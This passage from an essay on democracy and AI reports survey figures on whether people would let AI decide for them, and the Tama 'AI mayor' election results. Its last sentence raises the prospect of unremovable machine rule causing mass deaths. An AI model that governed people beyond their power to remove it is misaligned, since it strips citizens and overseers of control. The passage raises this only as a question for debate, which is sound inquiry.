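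In the most relevant survey, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. It found that 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, while 49.7% wanted one that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them. And 65.8% said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people. Many respondents therefore seem to draw Estlund's distinction between knowing better and being entitled to rule. The sample was not representative, since two thirds of respondents were under 35 and all had reliable internet access.

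People may also vote differently from how they answer pollsters. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with 150,000 inhabitants, a candidate for mayor promised in 2018 to let AI run the city and won about 4,000 votes. In 2022 the "AI mayor" received only 516, as *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports. Tama's voters knew they could choose someone else at the next election. None of these surveys included a question about whether people would accept machines they could never remove, or whether they would still want them if 50 million people died as a result.
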